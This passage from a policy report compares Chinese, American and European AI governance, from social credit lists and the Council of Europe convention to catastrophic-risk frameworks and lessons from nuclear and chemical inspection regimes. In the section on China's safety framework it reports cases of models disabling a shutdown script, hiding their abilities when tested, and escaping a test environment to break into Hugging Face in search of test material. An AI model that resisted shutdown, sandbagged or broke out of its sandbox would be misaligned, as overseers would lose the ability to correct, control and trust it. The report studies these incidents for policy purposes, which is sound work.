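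The courts run the best-known blacklist. A person who can pay a court-ordered debt but refuses to may lose the right to buy plane and high-speed rail tickets. Some cities have also run points schemes. In Rongcheng, on the east coast, residents started with 1,000 points and could gain points for volunteering or lose them for traffic offences. Sesame Credit, which foreign reports often confused with the state system, is a commercial product from Ant Group.

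Risse goes too far in writing that the system makes "algorithmic governance of citizens pervasive", since a list of debtors needs only a court order and a database. The stronger criticism is that people have few ways to challenge a listing, which would be true even if clerks did all the work by hand.

The EU's ban on social scoring would not cover much of this. It applies to AI systems that rate people over time by their behaviour or personal traits, if the rating causes them harm in an unrelated setting or harm out of proportion to what they did. A court's list of debtors and a points scheme that officials run by hand involve no AI rating.

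China has already accepted a broader statement than the EU's. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, which China and the other member states adopted, says AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance. The recommendation isn't binding and created no inspectors, and China agreed to it while carrying out surveillance in Xinjiang.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The nearest thing to a binding global text on AI and rights is the AI convention of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU. The convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, applies existing human rights duties to AI. It requires governments to protect equality and privacy, and to make sure that AI doesn't undermine judicial independence (Council of Europe, 2024). People whose rights an AI system has violated must be able to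 complain to a competent authority and get enough information to contest the decision. Each country must also have an independent body to oversee compliance.

The convention has two large gaps, on private companies and national security, and different Western governments wanted each one. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) reconstructs the negotiations from interviews. The United States, supported by Canada, Japan and the UK, refused binding duties for private companies. The EU wanted the rules to cover companies by default, but its members insisted on excluding national security.

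As a compromise, the convention fully covers public authorities and the companies that act for them. For other companies, each country may either apply the convention's principles or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose the first option and Ukraine the second, while the EU will rely on the AI Act. Governments don't have to apply the convention to national security activities, although they are still expected to respect human rights law when carrying them out. China could use the same exemption for its activities in Xinjiang if it joined.

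The convention is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, the Dutch government's treaty record, lists 21 signatories as of 23 October 2026, including the United States, the UK, Canada and Japan, but only the EU had ratified. The EU signed on behalf of its 27 countries but is not a Council of Europe member, so its ratification does not count towards the three. Hoxtell considers US ratification highly unlikely under President Trump.

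Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian analysis, suggests why governments hesitate to ratify the convention. Signing improves a government's reputation at once, while ratifying takes work at home. Ratification would also set up a conference of the parties that could gradually develop shared expectations. Signing still has some legal effect, because international law forbids signatories to defeat a treaty's purpose before they ratify it. But even in force, the convention would not create an international regulator. The conference could discuss members' reports and make recommendations, but it would have no inspectors or power to punish.

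China would find it very hard to join the convention, although Hoxtell calls it universally open to accession. The countries that helped to draft the convention can sign it, and these include Argentina, Mexico and the United States but not China, according to a note by the Council of Europe (2025) treaty office. Any other country needs an invitation, which the Council can issue only after the convention enters into force and only if every party agrees. A single party could try to block China's invitation, for example Norway on its own or Lithuania through the EU's internal debates.

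China would also have to accept almost the whole text, since the only reservation allowed concerns the division of powers in federal states. It would therefore have to accept the clause on judicial independence, a principle that China's chief justice denounced in 2017 as a false Western ideal.

### Development as a human right

Beijing objects to making rights standards a condition of entry. It regards subsistence and development as the primary human rights, because people in extreme poverty can make little use of the others. China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative says that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their social system, and opposes drawing ideological lines to hold some of them back. On this view, rights conditions let rich democracies write the rules and decide who may benefit from the technology.

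Some evidence supports that complaint. Hoxtell reports that US negotiators wanted the convention to cover national security partly so that countries such as China could not join without accepting limits on their security services. Few countries from the global South took part in the talks. The UN General Assembly recognised the right to development as early as 1986, with only the United States voting against.

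UN human rights bodies accept a right to development but reject ranking it above other rights. The 1993 Vienna Declaration, which China and other governments adopted, says that a lack of development cannot justify restricting internationally recognised rights. The 1986 Declaration on the Right to Development also treats all human rights as indivisible. Risse gives the Chinese government great credit for lifting hundreds of millions of people out of poverty, and sees no conflict between that and criticism of its surveillance.

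China's argument is strongest on membership and money. It supports giving poorer countries a vote, computing power and help with testing, even if their courts are weak, but it doesn't justify leaving someone in Xinjiang unable to challenge a risk score.

### Does any government have the power, the reach and the commitment?

Risse argues that AI regulation can serve human rights only where three conditions all hold. *Technological power* means the regulator has authority over much of the leading development, computing and data. *Governance reach* means it can enforce its rules on the main developers and users. *Rights commitment* means rights limit both the state and companies, even when this is inconvenient.

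In Risse's account, no major jurisdiction meets more than two of the conditions. China has power and reach but lacks the commitment to rights. The United States has the power but has failed to govern it, and Risse also sees serious shortcomings in its record on rights. The EU has the commitment to rights but builds few of the leading systems. Risse calls this a trilemma but concedes that it isn't a strict one, since each government could in principle reform and meet all three conditions.

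The claim that all three are necessary is too strong. In 2023 Ireland's privacy regulator fined Meta, an American company, €1.2 billion under EU law for transferring Europeans' data to the United States. The EU can therefore protect some rights against companies whose technology it doesn't control. Risse points out that it has less influence over how a model is trained in California.

Risse may also be too generous to the EU. The Digital Omnibus postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, partly to ease the burden on business, and EU members kept national security out of both the Act and the convention. With these concessions, the EU's commitment only partly meets Risse's own definition.

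The United States seems to lack the will, more than the means, to protect privacy or prevent discrimination. Its use of export controls against Fable 5 shows that it can act forcefully towards its own developers, but it has not chosen to use comparable force for either purpose.

If no government meets all three conditions alone, combining American and Chinese power with European law in a joint body would not solve the problem, because joining would not by itself commit the other members to rights. Even if European members wrote strong rules, China could still keep the body's inspectors out of its police databases.

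Risse himself proposes narrower measures: compulsory reporting of serious AI failures, a fund to help poorer countries govern AI, and a few outright bans, including one on exporting AI for mass surveillance. The Carnegie Endowment found that at least 75 countries were using AI surveillance by 2019, a figure Risse mistakenly gives as the number reached by Chinese surveillance technology. Chinese companies supplied 63 of those countries and American companies 32, so an export ban would cost companies in both China and the United States money. Its inspectors would have to decide whether a city that buys 5,000 cameras for traffic management is also buying a system for tracking its residents.

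## Do China and the West agree on catastrophic and existential risk?

Chinese, American and European policymakers largely agree on which catastrophic risks AI poses. Their documents all cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and *loss of control*, in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. They disagree on what developers should be required to do about these risks. The EU requires companies to assess the risks, and California requires the largest companies to publish how they manage them, while China's documents on the subject are still advisory. Neither the US nor the Chinese government accepts a limit on how capable a model may become.

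### Three versions of a Chinese framework

TC260, the committee behind China's chatbot standard, has published a new version of its *AI Safety Governance Framework* every September since 2024. No version is legally binding. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the CAC was in no hurry to issue more binding law after its rules on generative AI, and used TC260's yearly updates to maintain its own influence.

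Version 1.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework sorted risks into those inherent in the technology and those that come from using it. It gave little space to catastrophic risks. One item covered the use of AI to help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Another, filed under ethics, described a future AI that copies itself, gathers resources and tries to seize control from people.

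Version 2.0 of the framework added a group for wider effects on society, such as job losses, and five risk levels from "low" to "extremely serious", according to SESEC's summary, *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. It also went further on weapons. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls the new passage perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgment that AI training takes in knowledge with military uses. The framework warned that terrorists could extract that knowledge, and advised developers to keep sensitive weapons data out of training. For loss of control, it suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control" in extreme situations. It also discussed the dangers of open-weight models, but proposed little beyond stronger assessment.

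By version 3.0, some of the behaviour that TC260 had treated as a future possibility had happened. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, models that hid their abilities when they noticed they were being tested, and models that broke out of a test environment into real systems. In the preface, TC260 adds that AI has begun to improve itself and may develop faster than people can foresee or control. TC260 also calls for research into shared norms on catastrophic risk.

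The break-out was probably the one that the American company OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. Two of its models had escaped a test of their hacking skills and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Researchers had loosened the models' safety restrictions for the test but had not given them direct internet access. The models found a way online, apparently guessed that Hugging Face held material about the test, and went looking for it. Zhong Yan's (2026) commentary *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who will take the blame if AI gets out of control?"), on the website of the party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, treated the incident as proof that loss of control is a real danger and that the United States pays too little attention to safety.

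Version 3.0 also has a long appendix on *agents*, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, a Korean analysis, compares the appendix to personnel management. Each agent gets an identity and as few permissions as possible, a person approves its high-risk actions, and the operator withdraws its credentials when taking it out of service.

An American negotiator could accept nearly all of this and still have to reject the document as a whole. TC260 makes promoting AI innovation the "first task". It also lists other countries' export controls among the risks inherent in AI, because they can cut off the supply of chips and software. US policy treats those controls as a way to protect national security.

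### From the laboratories to the party's journal

Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, published a more technical framework in July 2025. It is voluntary and resembles the safety policies of Western AI companies. For each dangerous ability, it sets a red line that no model should cross and a lower yellow line as an early warning. The lab tested leading models that month, though those models are now old. None crossed a red line, but most were past the yellow line for persuasion, and the testers couldn't rule out that most were past it for biology and chemistry too.

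China also has a counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and the United States. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which started in February 2025, describes itself as that counterpart, according to the Carnegie Endowment. It is a network of existing institutions and cannot order a company to hand over a model. Its Chinese name puts "development" before "safety".

Concern about loss of control has since reached the party leadership. Xi Jinping used the phrase in July 2026 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* identifies this as his first known mention of the risk specifically in connection with AI. It questions whether the speech showed concern about *alignment*, the problem of giving an AI system the goals its makers intend. Xi may have meant something broader.

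An essay in *Qiushi* four months later was more explicit. Qing Yuan (2026), in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"), wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival. Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*. The post adds that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view, not a change of policy, and that the essay does not call for slowing down.

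The essay's proposals are much milder than its warning. Qing opposes imposing a single regulatory template on all countries and wants cooperation to start with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, disease monitoring and disaster relief. Cooperating on these wouldn't make a runaway model less likely. Qing also calls for firm red lines and for AI to stay under human control, but doesn't say where the lines should be or who should enforce them. An essay in a party journal doesn't bind companies, though officials read *Qiushi* for guidance on the leadership's thinking.

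In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai found its GLM-5.3 model so good at exploiting security flaws that it delayed releasing the model's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Chinese law probably did not require this. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst interviewed in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, points out that the binding rules apply to services for the public, and that releasing weights may not clearly count as such a service.

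### What Western governments require

The US federal government relies on voluntary arrangements. A June 2026 executive order covers access before release, and in September President Trump announced a voluntary agreement with the heads of leading technology companies. Báo Mới's *Ranh giới mong manh*, a Vietnamese report, notes that some experts think letting companies supervise themselves is not enough.

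Binding American rules on catastrophic risk come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve an AI system giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. A company can be fined up to $1 million per violation, but the state doesn't decide whether a model is safe enough to release. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar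 requirements.

The EU's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models above a compute threshold pose "systemic risk". Their developers must test them, including by simulating attacks, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A code of practice names four risks that companies should always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't follow it must show another way that it complies with the law. The European Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026. These duties also apply to Chinese companies that offer such models in the EU, so the EU already has some binding authority over them.

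Britain's AI Security Institute tests models for much the same dangers, but by agreement with the companies. It cannot block a release.

### Comparing the rules

| | China | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Advice, expanded in 2026 | State law; voluntary federal tests | Developers must assess |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Advice, expanded in 2025 | State law; voluntary federal tests | Developers must assess |
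| Loss of control | Advice, expanded in 2025 and 2026 | State law | Developers must assess |
| Persuasion | Binding rules on political content | Not in California's definition | Developers must assess harmful manipulation |
| Compute threshold | None | 10<sup>26</sup> in California and New York | 10<sup>25</sup> |
| Testing before release | Compulsory for public chatbots, mainly on content | Voluntary at federal level | Compulsory, done by the developer |
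| Incident reporting | Serious cybersecurity incidents, usually within 4 hours | California: 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | "Without undue delay" |

China could probably require tests for catastrophic risks faster than the United States could. It already makes companies pass an assessment before they launch a public chatbot, and the CAC could add questions about pathogens to it. US government testers examine models for dangerous abilities, but no federal law requires companies to give them access. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn its framework into binding standards much faster than the United States would turn comparable guidance into law. TC260 published a plan for the standards only four months after version 1.0 of the framework, and the rules on labelling AI-generated content were among the first results.

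Chinese regulators would still see a model late in its development. Zhao notes that they can inspect training data and algorithms, but no independent evaluator has a right to stay inside a laboratory while it trains a model. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has proposed giving evaluators that right at American companies, with checkpoints once a model shows specified dangerous abilities, but no US law requires this either.

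A common compute threshold looks like an easy compromise, since it depends on arithmetic and not on political values. But the choice of number matters a great deal. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters a model uses for each word fragment, multiplied by the number of fragments in its training data. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, used 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion fragments:

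6 × (37 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (14.8 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations

That is a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of California's, although the model competed with some of the best American ones of its time. A treaty with a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> could therefore cover American companies with large data centres and miss efficient Chinese competitors. China might like that, but the US Congress almost certainly would not. A lower threshold would cover more Chinese models, but also many harmless ones. It would be fairer to combine a compute threshold with a short test of dangerous abilities, which would also cover dangerous models trained with little compute. Inspectors would also need a way to check the declared compute, a problem similar to one that nuclear inspectors face.

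The definitions used in incident reporting have a similar gap. Under California's law, loss of control of a model is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury, and there is no sign that the break-in at Hugging Face injured anyone. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also be reportable, but only under narrow conditions. OpenAI might therefore have had no duty under that law to report one of the clearest cases of an AI system escaping its limits. China's four-hour rule applies to network operators, so a hacked company might have to report the break-in while the developer of the model that did it would not. TC260's guidelines on responding to AI emergencies do not explicitly cover frontier risks, according to *AI Safety in China #23*.

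An international rule could close this gap by requiring a report whenever a model gains access to a system its operator did not authorise it to enter, whether or not anyone is hurt. China and the United States agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, but they have not yet published a definition of "incident".

### How far the evidence supports convergence

*Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 40 Chinese and American policy and company documents in their original languages and found strong or moderate overlap on several subjects, including the transparency of algorithms and the reliability of AI systems. These subjects are broader and less contentious than weapons or loss of control, and nobody has yet shown a comparable overlap in binding rules. The study predates versions 2.0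 and 3.0 of the Chinese framework, which would probably increase the overlap on risks.

Chinese and American experts may be closer than their governments. A publication from CISS, Tsinghua University's security studies centre, describes continuing unofficial talks between specialists from the two countries on loss of control, cyberattacks and biological risks. Its contributor found that many on both sides have similar concerns about where AI is heading. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also devotes a section to assessing loss-of-control risk. Agreement on research priorities does not commit any government to a rule, but a regulator's inspectors would need the tests that such research produces.

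The behaviour of the models gives less reason for optimism. Concordia AI runs a monitoring platform that scores Chinese and Western models on the same tests of dangerous abilities and safeguards. Its first report, in November 2025, covered 50 models from 15 companies. According to headlines in Concordia's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, safeguards against misuse were improving in May 2026 while safety against loss of control stagnated, and by August the platform's risk scores had risen severalfold and multiple models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia had launched a new version of the platform in July, so a change in method may account for part of that increase.

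AI companies' safety practices differ within the West as well as between China and the West. By the end of 2025 about a dozen companies had published frontier safety policies, none of them Chinese. But when the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, graded companies' safety practices that December, the American companies xAI and Meta got grades in the D range, as did the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got grades between C and C+. A regulator that made every developer meet the standards of the best three would create new work for companies in both countries.

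Chinese institutions also disagree about priorities. *AI Safety in China #24* reports that, around the end of 2025, a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of very advanced AI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. The think tank also found most coding models poorly protected against misuse for cyberattacks. The government's arms control white paper from the same period covered the combination of AI and dual-use chemicals but left out AI-aided biological weapons and cyberattacks.

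The ranking predates the Hugging Face break-in and version 3.0, so the think tank may have changed its view. Even if it hasn't, a low ranking matters less for inexpensive rules. Testing whether a model can escape its environment costs little compared with training the model. A government that thinks loss of control is unlikely would have little reason to accept a requirement to stop training, which would cost far more.

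### Persuasion

Risk documents from both sides include persuasion, but a shared word would do more harm here than for any other risk. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added a threshold for models that could change people's beliefs and behaviour at scale in high-stakes situations (SiliconANGLE, *Google DeepMind expands frontier AI safety framework*, 2025). The EU's code covers harmful manipulation. But OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks in its main safety framework in April 2025, so Western companies don't all agree that it belongs on the list.

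China ties the subject much more closely to political control. OhmyNews reports that version 3.0 lists ideological security and "cognitive warfare" among its risks, and that American documents have no equivalent. In her Straits Times column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke argues that Beijing worries less about rogue AI killing everyone than about people using AI to tear society apart. Both concerns can be sincere. Fake audio of a politician just before an election can do real damage in any country, and *Qiushi*'s essay lists such fakes among its examples.

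The trouble starts with designing the test. Suppose 1,000 people discuss a political question with a chatbot and 120 of them change their minds, a score of 12%. A European tester might ask whether the chatbot moved them with false claims about a candidate. A Chinese tester could get the same score when measuring support for the Communist Party's account of Tiananmen, and fail the chatbot for changing minds with accurate facts.

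A test limited to deception would not fully resolve the disagreement, because the testers would first have to agree on what is true. China and the West could agree more easily on narrower subjects, such as whether a model can trick someone into revealing a password or transferring money. An international regulator would do better to test for this kind of fraud and leave political persuasion to each member.

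### Are the Chinese statements sincere?

Sceptics have considerable evidence for their view that Chinese warnings about AI are diplomacy. The warnings are not binding, and many come with a call for global governance led by the UN, where China has more influence than in Western groups. When Amodei and other American executives proposed slowing frontier development in September 2026, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering" (Lee 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). Two months later, Global Times' *The real reason why US media is freaking out over China’s AI* mocked the American debate and described China's as more clear-eyed.

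Gao Wen's position is harder to interpret. Gao co-wrote the 2021 paper on runaway self-improvement and advises the government on AI strategy. According to SIA's *Китайские эксперты не видят необходимости замедлять развитие ИИ*, a Russian news report, Gao told a forum in Hong Kong that development comes first and that fears should not lead to restrictions on it. But Gao made an exception for systems that could exceed their design limits or change their own goals, which are the systems that worried Gao in 2021.

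Sheehan and Singer tested the diplomatic explanation against version 2.0 of TC260's framework and concluded that it was written mainly for Chinese regulators and developers. They concede that version 2.0 came with an official English translation and refers to China's global AI initiative. But TC260 released it during a domestic cybersecurity week, not at the UN General Assembly a week later, and earlier work on the framework had already led to Chinese standards. Their argument is persuasive for version 2.0 but weaker for version 3.0, which TC260 released shortly before Xi's visit to Washington and which promotes the China-initiated WAICO by name.

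Kendra Schaefer, who follows Chinese technology policy at the consultancy Trivium China, offers another explanation for the mixed signals. In the firm's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, Schaefer argues that Beijing takes the risks seriously but won't accept that China's own progress is the problem. That fits the reaction to Amodei, whose proposal also included blocking chip sales to China and preserving the American lead. A Chinese official could believe the warnings about runaway AI and still see the proposal as an attempt to hold China back.

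Schaefer thinks a major security incident could lead Beijing to restrict open-weight models, but expects it to withhold details of the incident, as it did with COVID-19. If so, an international regulator would have to make incident reports compulsory and penalize late or missing ones, even if Beijing's concern about the risks were sincere.

The United States would also fail a strict test of sincerity. Julian Gewirtz, a former White House official for China, recalls in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Vice President JD Vance and other senior officials openly mocked AI safety at first. Gewirtz attributes the government's change of position in 2026 to Mythos, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities made the danger concrete. A government that changed its mind within months because of one model could change it again, so Beijing has reason to doubt American promises that lack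 legal backing.

### Limits that neither government accepts

President Trump has rejected binding limits more openly than Xi has. He called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy" that would benefit only China, and wrote before the September summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to Lee. At a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, he opposed global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day Trump said the two leaders had agreed on some "joint guardrails".

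Xi speaks more favorably of regulation, but China hasn't offered to limit its own models. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) quotes the foreign ministry calling for "all countries working together" on a global framework and saying no country can solve the problem alone. The ministry has not named a capability that would require a Chinese developer to stop development.

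For now, both governments would therefore reject a treaty that capped training compute or paused development. A duty to test models is more likely to succeed because it would not require either country to fall behind. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he expected the two governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. They could begin by testing whether models help with biological weapons or autonomous hacking. Both governments already treat these as dangerous, and they have little to do with what citizens may say. It would be harder to agree on what happens when a model fails, since a rule that only requires a test would still let the company release it.

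## What do nuclear, chemical and biological weapons bodies show about inspecting AI?

If companies were required to test their models for dangerous abilities, someone would need to check that they did. Governments have taken three approaches to checking on one another's weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) tracks civilian nuclear material to stop countries from secretly turning it into bombs. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects private chemical plants. The Biological Weapons Convention bans germ weapons but has no inspectors.

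Rival governments have mostly accepted inspectors when they got something in return and there was something physical to measure. For AI, inspectors could count chips, because training a leading model takes many thousands of them. But nuclear inspectors see little of what the great powers do, and an AI regulator would mainly have to inspect two of those powers.

### A bargain between Cold War rivals

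The first American plan for controlling nuclear technology, the Baruch Plan of 1946, would have handed all dangerous nuclear activities to an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history.

In December 1953 President Eisenhower offered a trade instead. Countries would get nuclear fuel and technology if they accepted *safeguards*, which are checks that they use both only for peaceful purposes. The Soviet Union joined the negotiations in 1955, and the IAEA began in 1957.

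Nuclear safeguards were limited at first. The first agreement covered one small Japanese reactor, according to Fischer (2007), a South African diplomat who helped draft the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency's general system of 1961 applied only to reactors below 100 megawatts. Inspectors had to give a week's notice of a routine visit, and the host government could choose their airport and route and send officials with them everywhere. Even so, the Soviet Union called safeguards a "spider's web" that would trap developing countries. India and its supporters accepted safeguards only when it became clear that they could not get American nuclear technology otherwise.

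Eisenhower had hoped the International Atomic Energy Agency would reduce the superpowers' stocks of bomb material until neither could launch a knock-out first strike, but by 1957 there was no prospect of this happening soon, according to Fischer's *Looking back*.

In 1963 the Soviet Union unexpectedly began to support safeguards fully. Fischer attributes this partly to the thaw after the Cuban missile crisis and Moscow's quarrel with China, but above all to Soviet worry about West Germany's nuclear programme. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, then required its members without nuclear weapons to put all their nuclear material under safeguards. Washington and Moscow could agree on this because it let them watch other countries without opening their own weapons plants.

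### From a declaration to the Security Council

A country without nuclear weapons begins by declaring its nuclear material and giving the IAEA the design of each plant. Plant operators then keep up-to-date records of this material and submit itemised lists of what they hold, in what form and where. Inspectors check these lists by counting and weighing items and taking samples. They also leave seals and cameras to show whether anyone has moved material between visits.

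Suppose a plant starts the year with 400 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg and ships 250 kg. It should have 450 kg left. If inspectors find 447 kg, the missing 3 kg could be residue in the pipes, a measurement error or theft.

The agency judges such gaps against a *significant quantity*, roughly the amount at which nobody can rule out that a country could make a bomb. The IAEA's safeguards glossary also estimates how long a country would need to turn each material into bomb parts:

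| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

These figures determine how often inspectors visit, because inspectors need to notice a theft before anyone can finish a weapon. The figures are also partly political. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, and Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, calculates that the IAEA would need about twice as many inspections if it used that figure too. Its member states would have to pay for the extra inspections.

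When inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency find a breach, they report it to the director general, who takes it to the agency's 35-country Board of Governors. If the Board agrees, it tells the country to comply and reports the case to the UN Security Council. The agency itself can do little more than withdraw its help and suspend the country's membership. The Council can order sanctions, but China and the United States can each veto them. If an AI regulator relied on the Council for enforcement, the two countries that matter most could therefore block any sanctions against themselves.

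### The terms on which China joined

China joined the IAEA in 1984. The next year it surprised other delegates by offering to open some civilian plants to inspection, the Los Angeles Times reported in *China, in Surprise Move, to Open Some Atomic Plants for Inspection*. It was then the only one of the five recognised nuclear powers with no civilian plant under safeguards. Its safeguards agreement took effect in 1989, according to the IAEA's legal records, and China joined the NPT in 1992. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says that in 2002 the country became the first of the five to complete its domestic procedures for the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access.

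But China joined as a nuclear power, on generous terms. The five nuclear powers in the treaty keep their weapons plants outside the inspection system. Each offers a list of civilian sites, the IAEA chooses which to inspect, and the country can later withdraw material from inspection. For 2024 the agency could vouch only for material in "selected facilities" in the five countries, as Nuclear Engineering International reported in *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

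China's record therefore shows that Beijing will accept international inspectors on the same terms as Washington. It is weaker evidence that either government would let inspectors into its most advanced AI laboratories. A 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles is a closer precedent. Under that treaty, Soviet and then Russian inspectors kept watch outside a missile plant in Utah for 13 years, while Americans did the same at Votkinsk in Russia. China has no comparable treaty with the United States.

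### Chemical plants and germ laboratories

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, with both China and the United States among its first members. Its inspectors face a problem that AI inspectors would also face, because private companies make ordinary products from chemicals that can also be used as weapons. Phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War, is used to make plastics.

The OPCW sorts chemicals into three lists and sets the amounts above which plants must be declared or can be inspected. A government must declare any plant that makes more than 30 tonnes of phosgene a year, and the OPCW may inspect one that makes more than 200 tonnes, with five days' notice. Companies can cover equipment and put papers away if they show in another way that they are following the rules. The OPCW carries out about 240 industrial inspections in a normal year.

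American chemical companies helped to design this system and lobbied for the treaty. They had a commercial reason, because members may not trade certain chemicals with non-members. By July 2023, members had destroyed all 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons they had declared.

The treaty also lets any member demand a *challenge inspection* of any site in another member country, with as little as 12 hours' notice before the team arrives. The host may not refuse, and the OPCW's 41-member council can stop the visit only by a three-quarters vote. On paper, this is the strongest inspection right in arms control, but no country has used it in more than 25 years. A country that demanded an inspection and found nothing would look foolish and could expect a demand in return. US law nonetheless lets the president refuse a challenge inspection on national security grounds.

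Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons, which other countries helped to destroy. OPCW investigators later concluded that Syrian government forces had carried out further chemical attacks after joining.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1975 has a support office with a few staff and no power to inspect. The Soviet Union helped found the convention and then ran a huge secret germ weapons programme, which President Yeltsin admitted in 1992. A member that suspects another of breaking the convention can complain to the Security Council. Russia did so in 2022 with accusations about American-backed laboratories in Ukraine. Only China voted with Russia for an investigation, and the United States, Britain and France voted against.

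Governments spent more than six years negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations, visits and investigations to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. It argued that the visits wouldn't catch cheats but would expose biodefence work and drug companies' secrets. The draft might have failed anyway, since China, Iran and several other countries wanted it to loosen Western export controls.

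Washington's two arguments reinforced each other, because few governments will risk some secrets unless inspections catch cheats. Cheating is hard to catch in biology because an inspector can learn very little from the amount of germs in a freezer. A few vials can grow into enough for a weapon within days, in the same equipment that makes vaccines.

Inspecting AI would be partly like inspecting nuclear weapons and partly like inspecting biological ones. The chips resemble uranium because they are scarce and easy to count, but a finished model is more like a germ, since anyone with one copy can make more.

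### Objections to the comparison

Critics of an "IAEA for AI" argue that governments would first have to agree on the danger. Hiroshima had shown that a nuclear bomb could destroy a city, but the worst AI risks are still forecasts. Boudreaux and colleagues, cited by Hatz, argue that the NPT became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw restraint as a common interest. They consider a similar agreement on AI unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what stability would mean. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) predicts that American and Chinese experts surveyed now would give many contradictory answers, but that their views will converge as the risks become more apparent.

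The history of safeguards weakens this objection. The Soviet Union changed its mind about safeguards in 1963 mainly because it wanted inspectors in West Germany, and it could want that without sharing the American view of nuclear risk. Chinese and American documents already list many of the same AI dangers, so the objection is a much stronger argument against limiting how capable models may become than against requiring that they be tested.

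Another objection is that inspectors can't count AI models as they count uranium, which is heavy, radioactive and hard to make, because a model is a file that fits on a portable drive. The usual reply is that they can count the chips instead. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that each export-controlled nuclear good has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, and Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced processors.

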